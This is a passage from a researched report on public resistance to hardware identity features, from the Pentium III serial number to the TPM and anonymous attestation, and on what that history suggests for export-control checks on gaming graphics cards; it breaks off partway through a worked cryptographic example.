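# Consumer resistance to identity and attestation features in PC hardware, and what it predicts for gaming graphics cards

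## What are identity and attestation features, and why consider them for gaming graphics cards?

Identity and attestation features are hardware features that let someone other than a computer's owner identify the machine or check what software it is running. Examples include the serial number Intel put in its Pentium III processor in 1999; the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that Windows 11 requires; and Pluton, a security processor Microsoft designed for chip makers to build into PC processors. PC buyers, campaigners and manufacturers have fought some of these features, evaded some and accepted others.

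Gaming graphics cards, which draw the picture in PC games, are the newest candidate for identity and attestation features. The best cards in Nvidia's GeForce line can also run AI models, which is why the United States restricts their export to China and people smuggle them there. A built-in check of what a card is or roughly where it is might make smuggling harder, but it would also be in the PCs of many people who only want to play games.

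### Five features that are easy to confuse

The simplest of these features is a serial number that the manufacturer writes into the hardware and that software can read. Every mobile phone has one, called the IMEI. The phone network reads it when the phone connects, which lets an operator bar a stolen handset. A serial number doesn't prove much, because anyone who controls the software that reports it can substitute a different one.

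A root of trust deals with that weakness. It is the protected part of a chip that holds secret keys and signs messages with them without releasing them. In a bank card, for example, the payment terminal sends the chip the purchase details, and the chip sends back a code that only its key could have produced. A thief who records the exchange can't make a working copy of the card.

Attestation builds on the root of trust. It is a signed statement by hardware about its identity or the software it is running, which a remote party can check. Many banking apps on Android phones depend on it. The phone signs a statement that it is running an approved system, and without that statement the bank can refuse to serve the app. Most people never notice unless they install a different operating system and the app stops working.

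Location verification means any method of checking whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. American betting apps similarly check that a phone is inside a state where the bet is legal. Graphics cards lack the satellite receiver that phones have, so one leading proposal for chips is to time how long a signed reply takes to reach a known server.

A remote lock lets somebody at a distance stop the hardware from working. This is why a stolen iPhone is close to useless to the thief. The iPhone's owner controls its lock, whereas the manufacturer or a government would control the lock on a graphics card under export control.

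| Feature | What it reveals | To whom | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable serial number | Which device this is | Any software that can read it, and whoever that software reports to | Often nothing, if the owner can hide the number |
| Root of trust | Nothing by itself | Nobody | The owner can't remove it but may be able to leave it unused |
| Attestation | The device's identity, its software, or both | Whoever requests the statement | The device works, but a service may turn it away |
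| Location verification | An approximate position, usually tied to one device | The manufacturer, the exporter or a regulator | Depends on the rule: a report, an investigation or a lock |
| Remote lock | Nothing, necessarily | Whoever holds the unlocking key gains control | The device may stop working |

These are worth distinguishing because an answer to one objection may not address another. Someone who dislikes a serial number usually dislikes being recognized, and a privacy safeguard might satisfy them, since attestation can show that a card is a genuine product of a certain model without showing which individual card it is. But people who object to a remote lock are worried about losing the use of something they paid for, which anonymity doesn't prevent.

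### Why AI export controls reach gaming cards

A graphics processor does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which both games and AI models need. The card's memory limits how large a model it can hold. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and the newer RTX 5090 has 32. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Compressed to four bits each, they take up half a gigabyte per billion, so a single 5090 can hold a model of around 50 billion parameters with some working space left over.

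The US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The RTX 4090 does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second by Nvidia's specifications, so it scores roughly 5,285. The 5090 scores about 6,700. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license for China, even if its maker sells it for games. For comparison, Nvidia's H200 data center chip scores around 15,800 and has 141 gigabytes of memory.

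When the US tightened its export rules in October 2023, the RTX 4090 became the first gaming card on the restricted list, according to PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China*. Chinese gamers were affected immediately. The card's list price was $1,599, but The Star's *Nvidia's top gamer graphics card caught up in US-China trade war* (2023) found it on the Taobao marketplace for as much as $3,970. Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by taking delivery in another country. Any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China needs a license, according to an Nvidia filing quoted in TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China*.

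Nvidia has responded by making weaker cards for the Chinese market. Further US restrictions stopped sales of one of these, the RTX 5090D, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*. Its replacement, the RTX 5090 D v2, has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 in the full 5090. A Chinese columnist cited by Asia Times thought that most gamers would see no difference at 4K resolution, but that hobbyists training or running small AI models at home would. That is roughly what an export regulator would want. The next model down, the RTX 5080, falls outside the US controls.

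The next obstacle came from China. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough says China*, reported that Chinese customs told logistics firms and card makers in May 2026 that the D v2 would not receive import approval, and that Nvidia had no warning. Mujtaba, in *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2*, also reported that import permits were refused. According to Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, the Chinese card maker Colorful launched a new version of the card a month later and denied that China had ever banned it. Colorful has an interest in selling the card, so its denial doesn't settle the matter, but the launch is at least some evidence against a complete ban.

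US policy has meanwhile loosened for some stronger chips. A January 2026 rule, which the law firm Morgan Lewis describes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), allows case-by-case license review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory) under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits are roughly at the level of the H200, and both gaming cards are far below both limits. Exporters must still obtain a license, though, which smugglers avoid doing.

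### How much AI in China runs on gaming cards?

The available figures give the number of cards but not their share of computing. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* cited a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation processors to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. These chips comply with the export rules, so the figure covers legal demand and excludes smuggling. It also combines gaming cards with workstation cards, which Nvidia sells to professionals such as engineers and film studios.

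A million gaming cards would match at most about 300,000 H200s in processing performance, if every card scored just under 4,800. The real figure is probably much lower, because many of the cards would be weaker and gaming cards lack the fast direct links that let data center chips work together on one large model.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, priced at more than $35 billion in total, according to a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. These aren't gaming cards, but the orders show that large AI companies will buy hardware outside the data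 center range when they can't get enough of anything better. A check limited to GeForce cards would miss this demand.

### The smuggling

The best-known smuggling case is weaker evidence about gaming cards than its headlines suggest. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors charged him with smuggling over $300 million worth of servers containing American graphics processors to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). They allege that his company, EarthMade Computer, bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers about who would use them. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the company took in more than $176 million from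 two Malaysia-based shipping firms in the first ten months of 2024.

The case names both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, according to *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026), but it is unclear how many were actually moved. Kovar describes one order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s would cost about $32,000 at the inflated Taobao price, so those servers probably held data center chips. The RTX 5090 only went on sale in January 2025, after the period in which prosecutors place the scheme.

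C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, gives a similar impression. It traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, an average of about $30,000 each, which is many times the price of a gaming card. C4ADS believes its totals are too low because it could only count chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

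Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) looks closely at the trade in individual cards. Staff from the hardware review outlet traveled through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan to interview people along the supply chain. The investigation is opinionated and offers more anecdotes than totals, but the anecdotes are useful. One smuggler drove around the western United States with a testing rig in a Prius. A US-based buyer stripped down video cards and shipped the processors to Chinese companies. In China, the team met repairers who salvage processors from dead boards and refit them with more memory than Nvidia's official versions have. An identity feature meant to catch smugglers therefore has to be inside the processor, because a number stored elsewhere on the card is left behind when the processor is shipped without its board.

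American shops have already started using a paper version of the same idea. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* describes a customer who bought a ready-built PC with a 5090 and had to sign a promise that it would not leave the country. The store also asks for identification, and although the paperwork follows federal guidance on diverted goods, the declaration itself doesn't appear to be a federal requirement, as TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) noted. The form amounts to an identity check and a location rule, but nobody checks anything after the buyer leaves the shop.

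Inspectors can visit a data center later, but they can be deceived. In the case behind the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers to mislead inspectors. The basic appeal of checking in hardware is that a dummy can't produce a signature from a real chip's secret key. Inspection is even harder for gaming cards, because sending inspectors to millions of homes is impractical. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification or similar checks on exported AI chips, though it later exempted gaming cards.

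### Four kinds of resistance

The prediction that consumers will never accept these features is hard to test unless it specifies who would resist and how. Resistance can come from four sources.

Public protest covers petitions, boycott calls, complaints to regulators and hostile press coverage. Good evidence of it would be a dated statement from a named organization, a formal complaint or a count of signatures. Forum comments show that an objection exists, but are little help in estimating how many people share it. Publicity is also different from refusal, since the Micro Center customer told Reddit about the form but still bought the PC.

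Evasion by users means turning the feature off, fooling it or working around it. A published workaround shows that evasion is possible, but showing that it's common requires download figures or a survey of how many machines run without the feature. For gaming cards, a download count would not separate hobbyists who resent the check from smugglers who want to beat it, because both might use the same tool. Only the hobbyists' use is evidence of consumer opinion.

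PC makers refuse a feature when they leave it out or ship it switched off. Product specifications and default settings show this, preferably alongside a stated reason, since a company might drop a feature just to save money. Graphics card makers have less room to refuse than PC makers do, because Nvidia designs the processor and firms such as Colorful build cards around it. These firms can decline to sell a card, but they can't remove a feature that Nvidia has built into the chip.

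Industry lobbying tries to change a rule before it affects any product. US lobbyists must file quarterly reports on the issues they work on, and companies' letters and testimony provide further evidence. If a bill changes in a company's favor, that only suggests the company influenced it, unless a record connects the company to the change. Lobbying can also be mistaken for consumer resistance, because a company that opposes a requirement over cost or foreign sales has an incentive to say it speaks for its customers.

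## Why did Intel withdraw the Pentium III serial number?

Intel announced the processor serial number (PSN) in January 1999 and confirmed by May 2000 that its next processor would not have one. The PSN drew a boycott, complaints to regulators and a proposed state ban in that time, but consumers still bought the Pentium III in large numbers, so lost sales probably do not explain the withdrawal. Intel seems to have dropped the PSN because almost nobody had found a use for it and it had hurt the company's reputation. The protest contributed to both problems.

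### How the number worked

Intel wrote a 96-bit number into each Pentium III during manufacturing. The first 32 bits identified the type of processor, which software could already read on older Intel chips, and the other 64 were unique to each chip. Any program could read the number with a single instruction, without special permission from the operating system.

A program could use a second instruction to hide the number until the processor reset, which usually meant restarting the PC, according to *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999). Gladman was technology adviser to a British campaign group, Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, and Intel answered technical questions for the report. The restart requirement was meant to stop programs from quietly revealing a number that the owner had hidden, but it also meant that the owner had to restart before using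 the number for a purchase.

Owners could hide the number with the control utility, a small Windows program from Intel that could issue the hiding instruction each time Windows started. They could also use a setting in the BIOS, the built-in software that runs before Windows, if the PC maker had chosen to include one. The BIOS setting was harder to get around, but Gladman doubted that most owners would have the skill or confidence to change it.

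The Pentium III couldn't send its serial number across the internet by itself, although some early coverage implied that it could. CNN's *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products* (1999), for example, reported that the chip would transmit the number by default. In fact, a website first had to get the visitor to run a program that read the number and sent it back. Intel (1999) pointed out in the notes supplied with its utility that almost all browsers warned people before downloading such a program. But the warning was crude protection, because accepting the program let the site run whatever it liked, while refusing could block harmless features as well as harmful ones.

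### What was it for?

At the launch, Intel promoted two main uses for the serial number: safer internet purchases and asset management, or keeping track of a company's PCs. It also suggested that software makers could use the number to stop people from installing one copy of a program on several machines. In an outline included in Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*, Intel described the number as part of the groundwork for further security features in 2000.

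Asset management was a weak justification for the serial number. A company could already store an asset number on each hard drive or use the unique address in each network card. A number in the processor would survive a change of hard drive, but probably few IT managers badly needed that.

Internet shopping was a better use for the number. A shop could let customers restrict their accounts to registered machines, so a thief with a stolen password would also need the right serial number. But the thief could make software report a false number, as with any readable serial number. The cryptographer Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared this to an identity card that shopkeepers are forbidden to look at, so they have to ask for the number and believe the answer. The thief would still have to find out the victim's number, but this was only a small obstacle because a number that every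 shop can ask for is hard to keep secret. Attestation wasn't an option because the Pentium III had no secret key to sign the number with.

IT World Canada raised a separate problem that better cryptography would not have fixed. A shop wants to know who is buying, but the serial number identifies a processor. Several people may share a PC, and one person may use more than one PC.

Schneier, a fierce critic of the serial number, thought its only good use was tracing stolen processors. Chips were valuable enough for thieves to hijack trucks full of them, and a public database of stolen serial numbers would have made the chips very hard to sell. Intel had said it would not do this. Gladman also saw value in tracking stolen chips, and in catching dealers who sold slow processors as faster ones. Of all the proposed uses, tracing stolen chips is the closest to catching smuggled graphics cards.

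### The boycott

Intel announced the serial number on January 20, 1999 (Brand, *Intel Chip ID and Privacy*, 1999). Privacy groups objected almost at once, mainly by comparing it with cookies, the small files that websites leave on a computer to recognize it later. One company can't read another company's cookies, and the user can delete them, whereas the serial number would have been the same for every website and the owner could never have changed it. Companies could therefore have combined their records about one machine into a single profile, as the World Socialist Web Site's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999) explained. Gladman added that the number could link the pseudonyms somebody used on one PC, which is dangerous for people who rely on pseudonyms to criticize their government.

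Two days after the announcement, Representative Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House consumer protection subcommittee, asked Intel to reconsider. On January 25, the New Jersey company Junkbusters, which campaigned on privacy, and the Washington-based Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called for a boycott of all Intel products. London-based Privacy International joined them. The campaign changed the "Intel Inside" logo to "Big Brother Inside."

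Intel changed its plan about four hours after the boycott began. Originally, the number would have been readable every time the PC started, until the owner turned it off. Under the new plan, a software utility would hide the number unless the owner chose to reveal it.

Intel was reacting to bad publicity and to criticism it had heard before. The boycott was only four hours old and the chip wasn't yet in the shops, so Intel can't have lost many sales. A spokesman told CNN that the company had already been discussing the technology with Junkbusters for several weeks. Intel also had a launch to protect. Computerworld New Zealand reported that the company would spend more than $300 million advertising the new chip.

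The organizers welcomed the change but kept the boycott going. According to the Dutch trade paper Computable, they worried that software developers and online shops could force people to turn the number back on. The American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups also warned Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, in a January 28 letter that the feature could lead to a web on which people had to identify themselves to take part, whether Intel set the default to on or off. The letter appears in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999).

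I think the campaigners' best argument was that a default setting protects people only as long as no important service requires them to change it, though events didn't bear this out. If every bank had required the serial number, people could have kept it hidden only by going without a bank account.

Intel also met the organizers on January 28 but did not satisfy them. By February 8, according to Brand, EPIC was demanding that Intel disable the number during production and recall the chips it had already made. EPIC threatened to extend the boycott to any PC maker that shipped a Pentium III with a serial number. Intel did not recall the chips, and the number stayed in the Pentium III.

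The next argument was over business PCs. At a preview event on February 17, Intel said that many makers of consumer PCs were shipping the utility with the number off, but that the utility was not an issue for corporate customers. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, accused Intel of sleight of hand. He told CNNfn (*Pentium III battle persists*, 1999) that PC makers had always chosen the default, so Intel had promised something it didn't control. Intel's spokesman replied that the utility would be available for every Pentium III computer, on the hard drive, on a CD or from Intel, and that it would default to off.

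Catlett was right that Intel needed the PC makers' cooperation. The two sides also meant different things by "off by default". The phrase described what the utility did once installed. The chip itself still started with the number readable, and Intel stated in the notes supplied with the utility that the vast majority of Pentium III systems shipped with the number enabled.

### Gladman's objection: who decides?

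Gladman showed that because the chip started with its number readable, software could read it before Windows had loaded and run the utility that could hide it. Windows itself could do this, and so could any program the owner had installed, because programs can have Windows run part of them during startup. The owner might have set the utility to hide the number and never learn that another program had already copied it.

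The remedy was a BIOS setting that could hide the number before Windows or any installed program ran. Intel recommended that PC makers include the setting but leave the number on by default. According to Computerworld New Zealand, Intel reasoned that the BIOS was difficult for ordinary users, and that people who wanted to use the serial number shouldn't have to change settings there. But this default left the same difficulty to people who didn't want the number, and there were probably more of them.

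Gladman did not think that most software companies would read a serial number that the owner had hidden. In the UK, doing so would almost certainly have been a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The utility would deter honest companies, and a BIOS setting would deter practically all companies, because interfering with the BIOS can stop a PC from working. But Gladman did not expect either one to deter hackers, virus writers, the police or intelligence agencies.

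But Gladman thought that most of the debate about benefits and risks overlooked the important question of who got to weigh them. PC owners might reasonably accept or refuse some loss of privacy in exchange for safer shopping, and Intel had made that choice for them by building the number in without consulting anyone. Gladman did not object in principle to a serial number. The report asked Intel to consult the public in future, and asked PC makers to supply machines with the number hidden in the BIOS. It expressed sympathy with the boycott without joining it.

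This objection is harder to answer than a complaint about tracking. A company can reduce tracking with a better design, but if people mainly object to having no say, improving the design without asking them doesn't help much. The objection also implies that some critics would have accepted the same chip if Intel had introduced it differently.

In February, the German computer magazine *c't* announced that one of its writers had found a way around the software switch that made the number readable again without the owner's knowledge. Intel told Computerworld New Zealand that the method seemed to work only in theory, and that the utility kept checking the setting and would hide the number again.

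That spring, Zero-Knowledge Systems, a small software company in Montreal, demonstrated the weakness by putting a program on its website that revealed a serial number the utility had hidden. The New York Times covered the program on April 29, in a story that Geiger (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Intel & Symantec v. ZKS?*. Intel complained to Symantec, the maker of Norton Antivirus, that the program was hostile code. Symantec agreed, and its customers began to see a virus warning if they tried to download it. Symantec had a case, since the program did defeat a security setting, but the warning did not fix the weakness.

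At least one large PC maker didn't rely on the utility. IBM planned to disable the number in the BIOS, according to Tech Monitor. Other manufacturers were less definite, and just before the launch only some of them had agreed to include a BIOS setting at all. This was a mild form of refusal, because PC makers could keep the number switched off and still sell the chip. They gave up very little by siding with worried customers.

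### What did governments do?

Legislators and regulators in the US and Europe took an interest, but their proposals were usually weaker than they sounded.

On January 27, 1999, Steve May, a Republican state representative in Arizona, announced a bill to ban the manufacture and sale of processors with serial numbers in the state. GayToday's *Intel Chip Ban to be Introduced in Arizona* reported that he would introduce it in the Arizona House. The bill would also have stopped state agencies from buying computers with these processors, according to Brand. Intel had a major factory in Chandler, Arizona, which gave the threat some force, and the company asked for a meeting. Still, passing the bill would have been harder than announcing it, especially against a large local employer.

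On February 26, the day Intel launched the chip, four groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They asked it to halt shipments, require PC makers to securely disable the number in machines that already had the chip, and open an inquiry. Tech Monitor reported that the groups accused Intel of unfair and deceptive practices, partly because Intel had marketed the number as a security feature without mentioning privacy. The FTC indicated it would take the complaint seriously.

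The FTC was already suing Intel, alleging that it had used its monopoly power to withhold technical information from three companies. Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested to the World Socialist Web Site that a ruling on the serial number might come out of that investigation. Days later, on March 9, the FTC and Intel settled the suit, according to Democracy Now!'s *Intel* (1999). The case summary in the FTC's *In the Matter of Intel Corporation* covers access to technical information and doesn't mention serial numbers. If Intel feared that the two disputes would merge, it had much less reason to after the settlement.

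European law was a more serious problem in the long run. On February 23, 1999, the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted *Recommendation 1/99 on Invisible and Automatic Processing of Personal Data*, which covered software and hardware that process personal data without the user's knowledge. It did not name Intel, but it advised that products should not, by default, allow the storing or sending of information that identifies a user's PC from one session to the next. Where users couldn't delete such information, they should have a reliable way to stop others from reading it. A permanent serial number behind an unreliable software switch fairly clearly fails that test. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the same authorities enforced the data protection laws it was based on.

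The best-known European response was Leprevost (1999), *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance*, a study for the European Parliament's technology assessment office. It recommended that the Parliament's committees ask American agencies, including the NSA and FBI, what role they had played in creating the serial number, and that independent experts meanwhile assess the risks of surveillance and forgery. Depending on the experts' first results, the committees might then consider legal measures to keep such chips out of European computers. Leprevost considered the matter urgent because Intel had over 80% of the market for PC processors and the number could become a standard in Europe within months.

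In a European Parliament working document, Leprevost suggested that committees might consider banning the Pentium III after an investigation. The document stated that it did not necessarily represent the Parliament's views. Leprevost had written a version by April 1999, but the English edition appeared in November, nine months after the chip went on sale. Computable, reporting on the study, noted that the American protest had died down fairly quickly.

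### Did Pentium III sales suffer?

If the boycott hurt sales, the damage was too small to see in Intel's results. Intel shipped an estimated 23 million PC processors in the first quarter of 1999, or 79% of the market, up from 72% the quarter before. The Pentium III was on sale for only about a month of that quarter, but the boycott covered every Intel product and had been running since January.

The next quarter is a better test. Intel (1999) reported revenue 14% higher than a year before, and Barrett told investors that the Pentium III was on track to be the company's "fastest ramping processor ever." Tech Monitor reported that Intel expected it to overtake the Pentium II as its best-selling processor by the third quarter. Intel shipped a record number of PC processors that quarter. Its profit fell short of Wall Street's estimates, but CNNfn's *Intel 3Q misses mark* (1999) attributed this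 to falling chip prices and rising expenses.

Companies have reason to sound optimistic to investors, but American retail sales also show the Pentium III replacing the Pentium II at the top of the range during the first half of 1999. Its higher speeds and Intel's aggressive pricing of the slower versions drove the change. Intel's cheaper Celeron chips, which used an older design without the serial number, sold even better in shops. A few buyers may have chosen a Celeron for privacy, but saving money is a much more likely reason.

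Retail sales figures don't suggest that the boycott caused a rush of customers from Intel to AMD. AMD overtook Intel in US retail sales for the first time in January 1999, with 43.9% to Intel's 40.3%, according to Tech Monitor. But the boycott only began on January 25, and the Pentium III was not on sale until the end of February. AMD's strength was in PCs that cost less than $1,000. In April, when the Pentium III was in the shops, AMD's share of retail desktop sales was about 43%. The January and April figures come from different research firms and don't cover exactly the same sales.

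None of this rules out a small effect on sales. A 1% loss in the first quarter would have been about 230,000 processors, which is many customers but too few to stand out from the normal variation in chip sales. Buyers who objected to the serial number could also buy the chip and leave the number turned off. AMD sold chips without a serial number, although it had not ruled out adding one.

### Why did nobody boycott Sun?

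Sun Microsystems put serial numbers in its UltraSparc chips before Intel put them in the Pentium III, as Brand pointed out during the boycott, but Sun didn't face a comparable campaign.

Sun's number most likely drew no protest because of who used its machines. Sun mostly sold workstations and servers to companies and universities, whose staff expected little anonymity on an employer's computer. Tying software licenses to a particular machine was also an old practice in that market. Unlike Sun, Intel proposed to recognize ordinary people when they shopped on the web, and it supplied most of the world's PC processors, so its number could have become a universal identifier in a way that Sun's couldn't. This explanation is an inference, since people rarely record why they didn't protest.

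A Microsoft controversy from the same spring supports this explanation. Network cards had carried unique addresses for years, and few people had minded. Then, in March 1999, the New York Times reported that Microsoft Office 97 put an identifier based on the network card into the documents people wrote. *Law and technology convergence in the data protection field* (Dinant, 2001) reports that Microsoft quickly published one program to stop this and another to remove the identifiers from existing files. The hardware hadn't changed, but people became upset when they learned that an obscure number could connect them to something they had done.

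This suggests that an identifier in a graphics card would not cause much protest by itself. Protest becomes more likely when ordinary owners learn that somebody intends to read the identifier, and why.

### Why Intel dropped it

*Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) was the first report, on April 27, 2000, that Intel would leave the serial number out of Willamette, the chip it later sold as the Pentium 4. An anonymous Intel source said that a management committee had heard from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the feature. The source said that the benefits of the planned security features did not outweigh the "bad rep" they would give Intel.

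Intel confirmed the decision a week later and explained it differently. A spokesman told The Register (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000) that newer technologies were better suited to security and asset management. Intel pointed to the work of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group that went on to develop the TPM. An Intel insider listed alternatives such as smart cards and digital certificates, but The Register observed that all of them had existed before the serial number. Intel officially denied that pressure from privacy groups was responsible, though the spokesman then admitted to "an element of negativity" around the feature.

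The anonymous account is more believable. Companies rarely like to admit that campaigners have beaten them, and the explanation that better technology came along fails if that technology already existed. The anonymous source described Intel weighing the feature's drawbacks against its tiny benefits, and didn't say that protest alone was decisive.

By then chips with the serial number had been on sale for over a year, but the number had attracted almost no users. May had cited Microsoft's plans to use it as a reason for his bill, but Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and didn't know of any software company that had. Another Intel spokesman conceded that the security industry hadn't adopted it, although some people who managed company PCs might be using it. Dinant found that no bank had used the number to identify customers, although Intel had promoted it for online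 banking.

Intel itself struggled to use the serial number. Its Web Outfitter service offered Pentium III owners websites with video and 3D graphics, and Intel hoped eventually to recognize those owners by serial number. In March 1999, however, Oldfield (1999) reported in *Network* that the sites would check only the type of processor for the time being, because many consumers were disabling the number. Oldfield gave no figures, and Intel's utility turned the number off by default, so some of those consumers may simply have left the setting unchanged.

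The lack of services was partly a result of the protest. A bank gains little from building a login system around a number that most of its customers hide. When Intel changed the default, it calmed the privacy groups somewhat but also removed most of the reason to use the feature.

The serial number would probably have had trouble catching on even without the protest. Older PCs and AMD machines didn't have it, so no shop could require it without turning away a large share of its customers. It was also too easy to fake to be of much use in a fraud dispute. It is impossible to say how much of the failure was due to the changed default.

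Lack of demand can't be the whole explanation, though. McCullagh reported that Intel also left hardware support for digital certificates out of Willamette, even though banks and finance firms had wanted it. The serial number's bad reputation seems to have spread to similar security features.

Fear of regulators is the least supported of the three explanations. It may have influenced the privacy staff who argued against the number, and a company with Intel's market share had good reason to avoid new quarrels with the FTC and European authorities. But Intel kept shipping serial-numbered Pentium IIIs while the complaints were fresh. Even when it announced the withdrawal, it said it would keep the number in the Pentium III, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000). If Intel had expected an order to stop, it would more likely have disabled the number in the chips it was already making.

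Intel could drop the serial number at the next redesign and lose very little, because no law required it and no important product depended on it. A manufacturer that has to add a feature to comply with export law can't drop it in response to bad publicity.

The campaigners did not get the recall they had demanded. Pentium IIIs with serial numbers stayed in use until their owners replaced them, and Intel dropped the number from the line with a new version in 2001. Intel later put a similar identifier in some of its processors, with little public notice.

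## How did attestation return to the PC after 1999?

Attestation returned in the TPM, which came from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), the industry group that Intel had pointed to when it dropped the Pentium III serial number. Between 2002 and 2004, critics attacked the TPM and a related Microsoft project, Palladium, mainly because they feared losing control of their PCs. Microsoft never shipped most of Palladium, but the TPM and similar features spread with little protest. Better privacy design helped, but it probably mattered less than the fact that few owners knew about these features and hardly any lost anything because of them.

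### How a TPM attests

A TPM's endorsement key, a pair of linked numbers, identifies the chip. The private half never leaves the chip, and anyone may know the public half. The manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the public half belongs to a genuine TPM. The pair is permanent because the chip calculates it from a secret seed, and the same seed and settings always produce the same pair, as tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019) explains.

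The TPM also keeps a record of the software that starts on the PC. Each piece of software measures the next one before running it, which means calculating its hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one character of the software changes. The TPM then combines this measurement with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

Software can only add measurements to these registers, not set them to values of its choice, and most of the registers reset only when the PC restarts. A malicious program can therefore falsify the measurements of whatever starts after it, but it can't erase its own measurement.

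In a simplified example, the hash function writes the old value and the measurement side by side as one number, divides that number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00.

| Software | Measurement | Number to divide | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 58 | 0058 | 58 |
| Boot loader | 23 | 5823 | 03 |
| Operating system | 71 | 0371 | 80 |

If someone alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 24, the register ends at 83 instead of 80. The order matters too, since measuring the operating system before the boot loader gives 79. With this toy hash, an attacker who altered the boot loader could easily bring the register back to 80 by reporting 68 for the operating system. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for a real hash.

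Now suppose a bank wants to check this PC before showing an account balance.

1. The TPM creates an attestation key, a second pair that it uses to sign statements.
2. The bank sends a random number, say 12345678.
3. The TPM signs a message that contains the random number and a hash of its registers.
4. The bank checks the signature, the random number and the register hash, which should match the one it expects from approved software.

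The random number prevents an altered PC from replaying a reply it gave before the alteration. If the register hash is wrong, the bank can ask for the PC's log of measurements and repeat the calculation to find which software changed.

The bank still has to check that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM, because anyone can generate a key pair on an ordinary computer. tpm2-software (2020), a project that publishes free TPM tools, demonstrates the usual test. A server encrypts a secret with the public endorsement key and names the attestation key in the same message. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both private keys.

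Attestation has limits even when all of this works. A hash identifies a program without showing whether it is any good. The registers describe the software that started, so they may not reveal a later attack on a running program. The whole record also depends on the first piece of code, which nothing else has measured.

### The privacy problem of one permanent key

Somebody has to see the endorsement key to do that test. If the PC sent it to every website, the key would be better for tracking than the Pentium III serial number was, because the owner can't substitute a false one.

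Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that putting the same key in every TPM would fail as a remedy as soon as someone extracted the key from one chip and published it, because nobody could then tell real TPMs from fakes.

The first workable answer was a trusted third party, the Privacy CA (certification authority). The TPM creates a new attestation key and sends it to the Privacy CA, which checks the endorsement key and signs a certificate for the new key. The bank sees only the new key and its certificate. If the PC uses a new key for each visit, the bank can't use the keys to link the visits.

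But the Privacy CA can connect them. If it shares its records with the bank, or somebody steals them, the bank can identify the TPM. The Privacy CA must also be available for every transaction while guarding very sensitive records. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, Camenisch thought it unclear who would provide such a service.

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published another answer, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), in October 2004. The TCPA's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks the endorsement key and certifies a secret number inside the TPM without learning it. The TPM can then prove that it has a certified number without revealing it. The bank learns that it is dealing with a genuine TPM, but the issuer can't tell the bank which one.

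A small example shows how a TPM can prove that it holds a secret number without revealing it. Suppose the secret is 6, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. The TPM computes 2⁶, which is 64, and sends the bank the remainder, 18. It then has to prove that it holds the exponent that produced 18.

- The TPM picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
- The bank replies with a random challenge, 3.
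- The TPM calculates 4 − 3 × 6 = −14. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it adds 22 and sends 8.
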